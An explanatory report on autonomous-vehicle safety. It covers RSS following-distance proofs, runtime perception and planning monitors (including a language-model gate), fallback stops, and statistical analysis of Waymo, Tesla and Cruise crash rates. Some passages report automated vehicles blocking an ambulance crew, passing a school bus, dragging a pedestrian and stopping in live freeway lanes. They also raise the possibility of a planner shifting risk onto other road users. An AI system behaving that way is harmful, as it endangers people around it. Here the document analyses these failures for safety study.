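No vehicle can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car with traffic on every side can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS has a narrower goal: the vehicle should never cause a crash and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors based it on the legal duty of care and expressed it as five rules. The vehicle must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not force its way through just because it has right of way, and it must be careful where visibility is limited. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must.

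The rule about hitting someone from behind has the simplest mathematics. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can at the moment when the car behind is accelerating. The smallest safe gap, d, is then:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the car behind | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
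| u | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| t | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Most it might accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least it will then brake | 4 m/s² |
| B | Most the car in front might brake | 8 m/s² |

During its half-second response, the car behind covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, about 65.4 metres in total. The car in front stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres. This matches the usual advice to stay two seconds behind, but at 30 m/s the same assumptions require a gap of 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds.

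When the gap falls below d, the car behind must brake at a rate of at least b once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that this works starts with the car at a safe distance. Whenever the gap first becomes unsafe, there is just enough room for the required braking, so the car reaches the next safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies again.

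RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. According to *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), two vehicles are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so cars in neighbouring lanes can drive side by side. The vehicle calculates its limits separately for each road user and obeys the strictest one.

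Mobileye's *RSS explained* describes RSS as a layer separate from the AI that makes the driving decisions. This separation is a large part of RSS's appeal, because a few lines of arithmetic can overrule a neural network's decision to move closer to the car in front, even if nobody understands why the network made it.

### What the proof depends on

The guarantee no longer holds if the perception system misses the vehicle ahead. The software then has no gap to compare with 40 metres, so the car can accelerate into a stationary lorry while its records show full compliance with the rule.

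It also fails if the braking figures are wrong. Uber's Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² in Tempe, harder than the 8 m/s² in the example. If the car in front braked that hard, a follower at exactly the "safe" distance would hit it at roughly 10 mph. If the follower could brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it would hit the car in front at about 23 mph.

Engineers could choose more pessimistic figures, but the gaps soon become impractically long. If they assume the car in front could stop instantly, the 40-metre gap becomes 65 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph) under many combinations of braking ability. The gaps ranged from 1.4 metres, for a follower with excellent brakes behind a car with poor grip, to 727 metres, for a follower on ice behind a car on a good surface.

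Koopman and his co-authors propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving safety within each one using figures that suit it. The vehicle then has to work out which region it is in. They accept that this doesn't remove the uncertainty, but weather data, maps and an occasional brake test can help the vehicle identify its region.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. It compares where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens before they stop if the follower has much better brakes. The original proof avoids this by assuming that the follower brakes less hard than the car in front, and Koopman and colleagues added a term for when it brakes harder. Their criticism is more persuasive because Intel, which was using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, paid for the research.

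The proof also simplifies the road. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in checking RSS formally, describes how the model measures positions along and across a lane, which leaves out the road's shape. On a downhill bend, turning uses some of the tyres' grip and gravity works against the brakes, so the true value of b may be well below the value engineers measured on flat road.

### People who may be there

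On the school street, the danger is a child whom no sensor can detect. The formula cannot include that child, so the planner has to consider where a child could be. If the taxi takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, it stops in 3.5 metres from 10 mph, 7.4 metres from 17 mph (the Waymo vehicle's speed in Santa Monica) and 13.4 metres from 25 mph.

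Suppose a child runs out between two parked cars at 3 m/s and stops in front of the taxi, which detects her as she emerges. If the taxi has left a metre and a half of clearance, she reaches its path after half a second, just as the brakes start to slow it. She is safe if she emerges further ahead than the taxi's stopping distance. If she emerges almost level with the taxi, its front will have passed by the time she reaches its path, and at worst she runs into its side. The taxi will hit her if she emerges within a stretch of road between these positions.

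| Speed | Stopping distance | Length of the dangerous stretch, 1.5 m clearance | Length of the dangerous stretch, 3 m clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3.5 m | 1.2 m | Almost nothing |
| 17 mph | 7.4 m | 3.6 m | 0.8 m |
| 25 mph | 13.4 m | 7.8 m | 3.2 m |

With 1.5 metres of clearance, some dangerous stretch remains at any speed above zero. Three metres would remove it at speeds below about 9 mph, but many streets don't have room for that much clearance.

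Slowing down helps a little less than the table suggests, because a slower taxi spends longer beside the parked cars. At the smaller clearance, halving the speed cuts the dangerous stretch to a quarter of its length but doubles the time in which a child might appear, so the chance of hitting one falls by half. The remaining collisions are also slower and much less likely to be fatal.

A planner that refused to accept any risk would therefore hardly move. Koopman and colleagues point out that if vehicles treated every parked car as certain to be hiding a child, the result would be "gridlock 24 hours a day". They propose adjusting the vehicle's caution to the likelihood of a child, which is low in the middle of the night and higher when children are nearby. After a ball rolls into the road, the vehicle should slow to a crawl. On the school street, the time of day and the map would justify a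 lower speed before the taxi detected anyone. How low depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the equations do not specify.

Some planners handle this by preparing for several futures at once. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, describe plans that begin with a single shared path and then branch. In one branch, the gap between the cars is empty and the taxi carries on. In the other, a child appears and the taxi stops. The taxi commits only to the shared path, where it must drive slowly enough that it can still stop if a child appears.

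*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) compares three versions of a planner in simulation as each approaches the crest of a hill, where a stationary car may be hidden on the far side. The ordinary version could not stop in time once the car came into view. The second version had a safety filter, which overrides the planner with full braking when there is barely enough room left to stop. This version stopped in time, but when the road was clear it sped up sharply until the filter restrained it again. The third version slowed down before the crest and never needed the filter.

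A vehicle can also lose sight of a road user it has already detected. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows a case in which a van or other vehicle completely hides someone. SparseDrive, one of the planners that Seyam and colleagues tested, stopped accounting for the hidden road user and planned a path through the place they were about to reach. The BeyondSight system kept an estimate of their position and left more room. This kind of memory would help if the vehicle detected a child before they walked behind an SUV, but not if the child had been hidden there from the start.

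### What runtime monitors look for

RSS can't detect errors in the world model, so engineers add runtime monitors that check for signs of trouble while the vehicle drives. Tesla's degradation detection software, for example, is meant to detect when glare or fog has blinded the cameras. Other monitors check for disagreement, unfamiliar objects, uncertainty or impossible movement.

A monitor can run several perception systems on the same scene and look for disagreement. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the lists of objects produced by several different AI models. A voting component excludes any model that deviates too far from the others before the software combines the rest. This works well when the excluded model is wrong, but it could be dangerous when that model is right, for example if only the lidar-based model has detected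 a child in the dark. When a vehicle is deciding whether to slow down, taking a lone detection seriously may be wiser than discarding it.

Disagreement between detectors is informative only if they fail independently. If two detectors each miss one child in a thousand and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same child about one time in a million. But two camera-based detectors facing the same low sun will often miss the same child, and the monitor will then find no disagreement.

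The Connected Dependability Cage has a second monitor that checks for objects unlike anything in the training data, such as the kangaroos that caused errors in Volvo's system. When the monitor flags such an object, the vehicle switches to a simpler perception system without machine learning. The simpler system groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits basic shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It can't recognise a kangaroo either, but it can detect a solid object in the road without having been trained on that kind of object.

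However, unfamiliarity is not a reliable sign of danger. A van with a strange advertisement on its side may trigger the monitor but pose no threat. The detector may also miss pedestrians even when its training data contains many of them, as the results for children suggested.

Uncertainty estimates come from inside the detector. Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF Entropy*, use a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Entropy measures how much the networks' outputs are spread across different labels. If five networks all label a shape as a child, the entropy is zero. If three label it as a child and two as a litter bin, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two labels. The planner receives the uncertainty along with the label and can slow the vehicle for an apparent bin that might be a child.

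The weakness is that the system usually assigns uncertainty only to objects on its list. If all five networks miss the child, the list has no uncertain entry that would make the planner drive more cautiously.

Impossible or implausible tracks are easier to catch, because the monitor needs only basic physics. In one test in *Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026), the software estimated that a distant object was approaching at 299.7 m/s, or about 670 mph. A simple limit on plausible speeds is enough to reject that estimate. Similar checks might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software repeatedly treated a walking woman as stationary. A monitor that kept its own record of positions, regardless of label, could have detected within a second or so that this "stationary" object had moved about a metre.

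### Vetoing the plan

Monitoring perception alone would miss many bad decisions. Peng and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,695 road-test takeovers reported to California for 2020. It attributed about 90% of them to software limitations. Of those, it attributed 35% to planning and 14% to perception. An independent checker therefore examines the planner's proposed path and can reject it, as the separate layer on Waymo's vehicles does.

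Xu and Sankar tested two such checks on a real incident. Just after an oncoming pickup passed a vehicle on a rural road, the vehicle's planner made a steering correction that sent the vehicle across the centre line and off the road, where it rolled over. The researchers didn't have the original planner, so they built a substitute that reproduced the mistake from the video.

One of their checks was a corridor check, which flags any path that leaves the lane. The other was a gate containing a small language model. The model reads a text description of the traffic, with positions and closing speeds, and labels what another vehicle is doing, such as yielding or passing. Ten times a second, the gate then calculates:

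score = (1 − the model's confidence) + the conflict between its label and the planned manoeuvre

It averages this score with earlier ones to smooth out brief errors. When the average passes a threshold, the gate blocks the manoeuvre and moves the planned path back towards the centre of the lane. In the rollover case, the model labelled the pickup as passing with a confidence of only 0.51. The conflict between that label and a path crossing the lane was 0.8, so the score for that moment was 1.29.

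The corridor check raised its alarm 300 milliseconds before the vehicle would have left the corridor, and the gate about 161 milliseconds before. Only the gate kept the vehicle on the road, but the researchers had set up the corridor check to raise a signal without changing the path, so this is weak evidence of which would work better in a car. Each check gave the same result in all ten replays, but the replays repeat the same decisions and so count as one test.

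False alarms were a serious problem. In 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving, the first version of the gate intervened nine times when it shouldn't have, each time because it treated the label "uncertain" as half a conflict. Xu and Sankar changed the gate so that an uncertain label could produce a warning but no intervention, which reduced false alarms from 1.54 to 0.34 a minute. The revised gate still caught the rollover, with about 166 milliseconds to spare.

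That is a large improvement, but 0.34 a minute is still about 20 an hour. In the recorded traffic that the researchers used to choose the revised threshold, the gate detected 63% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 35% of the other cases. A simpler rule that used only geometry detected more than three times as many conflicts as the language model at the same rate of false alarms. The gate was the fastest to detect four of the five failures in the study, which is some evidence in its favour, but five cases are too few to draw firm conclusions.

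The warning times also exclude the time perception takes. If the software needed 100 milliseconds to process each image, the gate would have only about 60 milliseconds left to change the vehicle's path. Treating uncertainty as a reason to abstain is another drawback, since intervention is arguably more necessary when the vehicle can't interpret the traffic around it.

### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can take a better action in response. The mildest response is to slow down or leave more room. Aslam and colleagues' system first excludes a faulty model, and switches to the simpler perception system if the scene is unfamiliar. If neither is enough, it can make an emergency stop or pass the problem to a human operator, who can set a different driving mode, stop the vehicle or drive it remotely. People can also make mistakes when they help, as in Austin, where a Waymo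 vehicle drove past a school bus because an agent gave it a wrong answer.

Many of these chains end in a minimal risk condition, usually with the vehicle stationary. Stopping makes the vehicle less likely to hit someone, but it also makes the vehicle an obstacle for everyone else. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 public reports of automated vehicles that behaved badly around traffic, police or emergency crews. Seven are about vehicles that stopped or got in the way. The rest include a car that drove at night without headlights and a Cruise vehicle that dragged a pedestrian.

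In Austin in 2026, an automated vehicle reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it away. During a storm there in 2024, several vehicles pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Each vehicle may have correctly detected that it could no longer drive safely and still stopped in a bad place.

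In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time, close together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. A breakdown in a human-driven car usually affects one car, but a whole fleet can lose its connection or meet the same software limit at once. Engineers who judge a fallback by its effect on a single vehicle will therefore underestimate the disruption.

These reports are good evidence that "stop when unsure" is too crude a rule, particularly near emergency crews. Tandon and colleagues recommend vehicles that can understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers and others with authority over traffic. The reports don't show how often stopping does harm, because the researchers had no count of the stops that prevented a crash or passed without trouble. Some entries also rest on complaints by city officials.

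### Two Teslas stationary on freeways

Stopping is most dangerous on a fast road. A lorry at 65 mph needs about 150 metres to stop if its driver takes a second and a half to respond and brakes at 4 m/s². At night, the driver may take much longer to realise that the car ahead isn't moving.

In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died after their cars stopped on American freeways. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (2026) describes a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October. A lorry tried to avoid it but clipped the back and pushed it into a second lorry. The highway patrol did not know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (2026) describes a pickup hitting another stationary Model 3 from behind on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, just after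 3 a.m. on 31 October.

Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In each report, Tesla recorded the car's speed as 0 mph and its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The company withheld the crash narrative, the software version and whether the car was within the system's intended operating area, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

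The public evidence is not enough to conclude that the software stopped both cars for no reason. Manufacturers have to report a crash if driver assistance was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A car braking at a moderate 3 m/s² can stop from 65 mph in under ten seconds, so the driver could have switched the system off and stopped the car within that period. The software might also have reacted to an object that wasn't there, or stopped the car because the driver was no longer responding. In that last case, it would be reasonable for the software to stop the car, but not in a live lane.

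Tesla told NHTSA that it has recorded data from both cars. The data could show whether the last braking command came from the software or the pedal, and what the software had detected at the time. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether these were perception failures, bad fallback decisions or something the drivers did.

Neither stationary car would violate RSS's formula for following distance. The formula makes the vehicle behind responsible for leaving enough room to stop, and a car standing still in a freeway lane isn't following anyone too closely. A car can therefore comply with a rule about who causes a collision while making a stop that any sensible driver would try to avoid.

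### Testing the assumptions

A proof that a vehicle won't hit the car in front replaces a question about crashes with several smaller questions that are easier to answer, such as how often perception misses a car within 65 metres and how many cars can brake harder than 8 m/s². Engineers can measure braking on a test track for each type of road surface, and Koopman and colleagues designed their small regions so that the worst case in each can be tested physically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the figures, since a company that chooses its own can shorten every safe gap by overestimating its brakes.

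The assumptions about perception are harder to test. Zheng and colleagues reviewed fallback planning and found that researchers usually have formal guarantees for physical hazards but rely heavily on testing for unfamiliar objects and scenes. A monitor that detects unfamiliar objects needs to have its own miss and false-alarm rates measured on scenes its designers did not use to build it.

Vehicles on the road can supply some of those scenes. Aslam and colleagues built a system that saves its sensor data whenever a monitor raises a flag, so that engineers can study the event and retrain the models. But if every detector misses a child and no monitor raises a flag, nothing triggers the system to save the data.

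## Crash rates of deployed fleets

A crash leaves a record even if no monitor flagged a problem. Companies in the United States have to report crashes, so researchers can compare a large fleet's crash record with human driving without knowing anything about the software.

Crash comparisons have to use rates, because a growing fleet will have more crashes even if its driving stays the same. In Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled while its crashes per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

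### What counts as a crash

NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order requires these reports and applies the same 30-second rule to an ADS as to driver assistance. The order originally covered almost any physical contact. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a vehicle that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. A revision in June 2025 raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports.

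Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes than automated fleets do. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so comparing all reported crashes would make an automated fleet look worse than it is. Researchers therefore prefer to compare crashes that both sets of records capture fairly well, such as those that injure someone or deploy an airbag.

Waymo publishes the best-known comparison and updates it regularly. The comparison counts an injury to anyone in the crash, whoever caused it. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo vehicle, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian's injury could count against Waymo in a later release. The comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle or it was parked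 in a proper space, and police databases don't count such vehicles either.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers also have to use the same unit. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then collides with another car has done no worse than they did, yet it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles per mile. The choice of unit matters because the national figures are 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

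### The human benchmark

The human benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over comparable driving. It is based on police records and official mileage figures for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its vehicles drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile. It also counts each reported injury crash as about 1.47 crashes, because NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of them. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its vehicles.

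The human benchmark varies widely between cities. Human drivers have an estimated 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates are 0.56 and 0.67. Waymo's larger improvement over human drivers in San Francisco is therefore due to the higher human crash rate there.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo's newest release covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The table converts the release's percentages into counts. The last column shows how far chance alone could have shifted each reduction, assuming the benchmark is right.

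| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The ranges come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. A fleet that averaged 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would have three or fewer about 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 0.6 would have three or more about 2.5% of the time. Any average between those limits is reasonably compatible with the three crashes observed. The limits are about 1% and 15% of the expected 58 crashes, which gives the reduction of 85% to 99%.

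Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. An error in the benchmark is more plausible, but the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for three crashes to be consistent with ordinary human driving.

An earlier Waymo release, covering 170.7 million miles through the end of 2025, reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes. The fleet had already had three such crashes by then. The reduction rose to 95% entirely because the fleet drove another 100 million miles without a fourth. This is weak evidence that the software improved, because a fleet that continued to crash at the earlier rate would drive that far without a serious crash about 17% of the time.

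Waymo's count will probably rise. Besides the Los Angeles crash in July, a September report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes an SUV that crossed three lanes and hit a Waymo vehicle head-on, allegedly seriously injuring the SUV's driver. In November, a fast-moving car in Phoenix hit a stationary Waymo vehicle and pushed it into another one, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. One person's injuries were life-threatening. If police recorded serious injuries in all three crashes, Waymo's total would rise to seven, because the Phoenix crash involved two of its vehicles and would count twice. The total expected of human drivers will be roughly 80 by the end of the year, so Waymo's would still be about 91% lower.

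### Comparisons using other data

The peer-reviewed version of Waymo's analysis appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the analysis found 85% fewer serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo still uses the method that reviewers examined, but they did not examine its newer figures.

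Insurance claims avoid the problem of unreported crashes in police data. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which concern damage that an insured party may have to pay for. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. Over 25 million miles, it had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer brakes and crumple zones don't explain much of the difference. However, claims depend on how insurers assign liability. If a robotaxi braked for no good reason and the car behind hit it, the claim might go against the other driver.

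The IIHS study is the more valuable check because researchers outside Waymo conducted it, using a different method. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo vehicles. Those vehicles drove about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% range 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

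Teoh and colleagues excluded 308 incidents with driverless Waymo vehicles as too minor to be reportable. These judgements were subjective, but about 140 of them would have to be wrong for Waymo to match the human rate.

The two studies' benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.33 and 1.73 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, which become 1.96 and 2.54 with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's figures are 1.95 and 2.49. In San Francisco, the same calculation gives 1.87, but Waymo's figure is 6.71.

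Geography probably explains most of that gap. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the places where its vehicles drive. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also contribute. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but San Francisco then accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers. With the lower IIHS figure for that city, the expected total falls to about 625 and Waymo's reduction to 71%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction falls further, to 57%. That probably understates Waymo's reduction, but it shows how much of the headline figure depends on the adjustments.

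Neither study fully matches the conditions in which people and robotaxis drive. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's vehicles may drive worse at night, or they may do more of their driving then. Pairing each automated vehicle's crash with human crashes at a similar hour, in similar weather and on a similar road could show which circumstances or manoeuvres are unusually common in the fleet's crashes. But it couldn't show how often the fleet crashes per mile in the dark, because crash samples don't record how far the vehicles drove. Researchers would need mileage by hour, and the official human figures are annual averages.

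### How well the objections hold up

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) argued that the question was open. That remains true for deaths and for most companies, but the claim is much harder to defend for injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates, especially since the IIHS study came out in July.

Waymo designed the comparison and has an obvious interest in the result. It replies that outsiders can reproduce the figures, because the crashes come from reports to NHTSA and Waymo publishes its mileage and the benchmark data. The mileage is the weak point, because no national rule requires companies to report it and IIHS relied on Waymo's own numbers. Even so, Waymo's injury rate would match the benchmark only if the company had exaggerated its mileage more than fivefold.

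The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says it uses this average because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with either average or attentive drivers. If attentive drivers would have had only half of the 58 serious crashes, Waymo's three would still be about 90% fewer. But beating an average doesn't make a vehicle safe enough, and Waymo makes that judgement separately, in its safety case.

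Injury rates can make a vehicle look safer when it is empty, because there are fewer people to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample, 25 of the 31 empty ones had crashes that caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 occupied ones. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, which is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain the drop in injury crashes.

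The crash rate per mile driven doesn't account for the extra miles a robotaxi drives without a passenger. If a robotaxi drives two miles in total for every mile with a passenger, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles become about 1.3 per million miles of passenger travel. That is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82%, and it is the fairer figure when the ride replaces a trip in the passenger's own car.

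Waymo excludes freeways from both its own crash data and the human benchmark, so the exclusion doesn't bias the comparison, but the results apply only to ordinary streets. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo vehicle and hit a pickup, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes that crash because it happened on a freeway. It would also exclude a similar crash on an ordinary street if nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, even if that vehicle's driving had provoked the manoeuvre.

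Software changes are a more lasting problem, because the total mixes many releases. Suppose a faulty release tripled the risk of a serious crash and stayed in use for eight weeks. At 4 million miles a week, it would cause about one serious crash, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Minor injuries are more useful for detecting a faulty release, since Waymo would normally expect about 21 injury crashes in the same period and might notice 35. Waymo says it combines releases because smaller samples have less statistical power, and that it evaluates each release separately before using it on the road.

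### Other companies' vehicles

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but without mileage data, those counts don't show which company had the higher crash rate.

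They could compare the kinds of crash. They judged that the Cruise vehicle was or may have been the main contributor in 9 of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Tesla's robotaxis had three reported crashes in their first month, over about 7,000 miles, according to Futurism's *Wreck Less*. That is about 430 per million miles. Driverless Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample had about seven reported crashes per million miles, when companies had to report almost any contact. Even if Tesla was very unlucky and would average only 0.6 crashes per 7,000 miles in the long run, its rate would be about 12 times Waymo's.

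These figures are a reason for concern, but a poor basis for judging Tesla's vehicles today. They cover the first month of a small service, the mileage is approximate, and the crash count doesn't show how serious the crashes were. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* offers a later comparison, but it relies on "a dizzying number of assumptions". Tesla's far larger mileage with FSD (Supervised) can't replace driverless data, because a human driver is there to prevent some of the crashes. A better assessment would require Tesla to publish its driverless mileage and crash descriptions detailed enough for outsiders to classify.

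### How many miles would be enough

Deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before their absence means much. Suppose human driving leads to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. If a fleet has the same death rate, r, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse, that chance has to fall to 5%:

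e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but its vehicles have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Tesla reportedly travelling at 98 mph hit several vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty, stationary Waymo vehicle, according to DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*. In Tempe that September, a Waymo vehicle was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into it from behind and fell into the road, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The motorcyclist died. The driver of a second car involved in the crash fled the scene, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*.

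On these accounts, neither Waymo vehicle did anything obviously wrong, but leaving both deaths out would bias the comparison, because the human figure also includes deaths that the other driver caused. With the two Waymo deaths included, the formula for a fleet with no deaths no longer applies. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death, 578 million with two and 711 million with three. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could pass 578 million around the end of 2027 if there are no more deaths.

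The national death rate of 1.09 is a poor benchmark for a robotaxi fleet. It covers every kind of road, including rural highways and freeways. It also counts a death in a two-car crash once and divides by both cars' miles, whereas the fleet's rate would include the whole death but only the fleet's own miles.

Teoh and colleagues' data provide a better comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes. They were in at least two, and the compared data can't include more than three, because they contain only three serious crashes, a category that includes fatal ones. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time.

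Two fatal crashes against an expected six is encouraging, but chance could still explain the difference, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. AGI Friday repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's estimate that Waymo's vehicles are at least 3.2 times less likely than human drivers to be in a fatal crash, but these figures don't support so firm a minimum.

Serious crashes are a useful substitute for fatal ones because human drivers have them about ten times as often. However, the crash locations suggest that two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal, compared with about one in ten for human drivers. Three crashes are far too few to conclude that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly, especially since other people's driving seems to have caused both deaths. Still, they are a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

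A small improvement would take much longer to demonstrate. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles before the difference stood out clearly from chance. Waymo would take about 24 years to drive that far at 4 million miles a week, and would presumably have replaced its software many times by then.

### What crash rates leave out

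Crash rates leave out bad decisions that don't lead to a collision, such as the illegal school-bus passings in Austin. Near misses are much more common than crashes and could give earlier warning of a problem, but outsiders don't have comparable counts for the fleet and for human drivers.

The crash rate also doesn't show why a vehicle acted as it did. Futurism reports that the Waymo wasn't moving in 24 of the 45 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed in 2025, and was rear-ended in another seven. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a front wheel came off, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, but it counts the same in the rate as a crash caused by bad software.

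If Waymo's vehicles often braked without cause, other drivers should run into them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers hit Waymo's vehicles 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, although the uncertainty range barely includes no difference.

An overall reduction in crashes can also hide an increase for one group. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate. That result was based on only three crashes, and the uncertainty range was from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's much larger dataset now has 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than expected at the human rate, so the early result was probably chance. The same check isn't possible for children near schools, because Waymo's published categories don't separate children from adults.

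Waymo's airbag figures suggest that the safety benefit is greater for people in the robotaxi than for those in other vehicles. Crashes that inflate an airbag in the Waymo vehicle are 95% rarer than the human benchmark. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those that inflate an airbag only in another vehicle, which are about 55% rarer. The difference may arise because front airbags are more likely to inflate in a car that runs into another than in the one it hits from behind. A planner that protected its own passengers by shifting risk to other people could produce a similar pattern. Crash rates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, or to decide whether a reduction in total harm would justify distributing it less equally.

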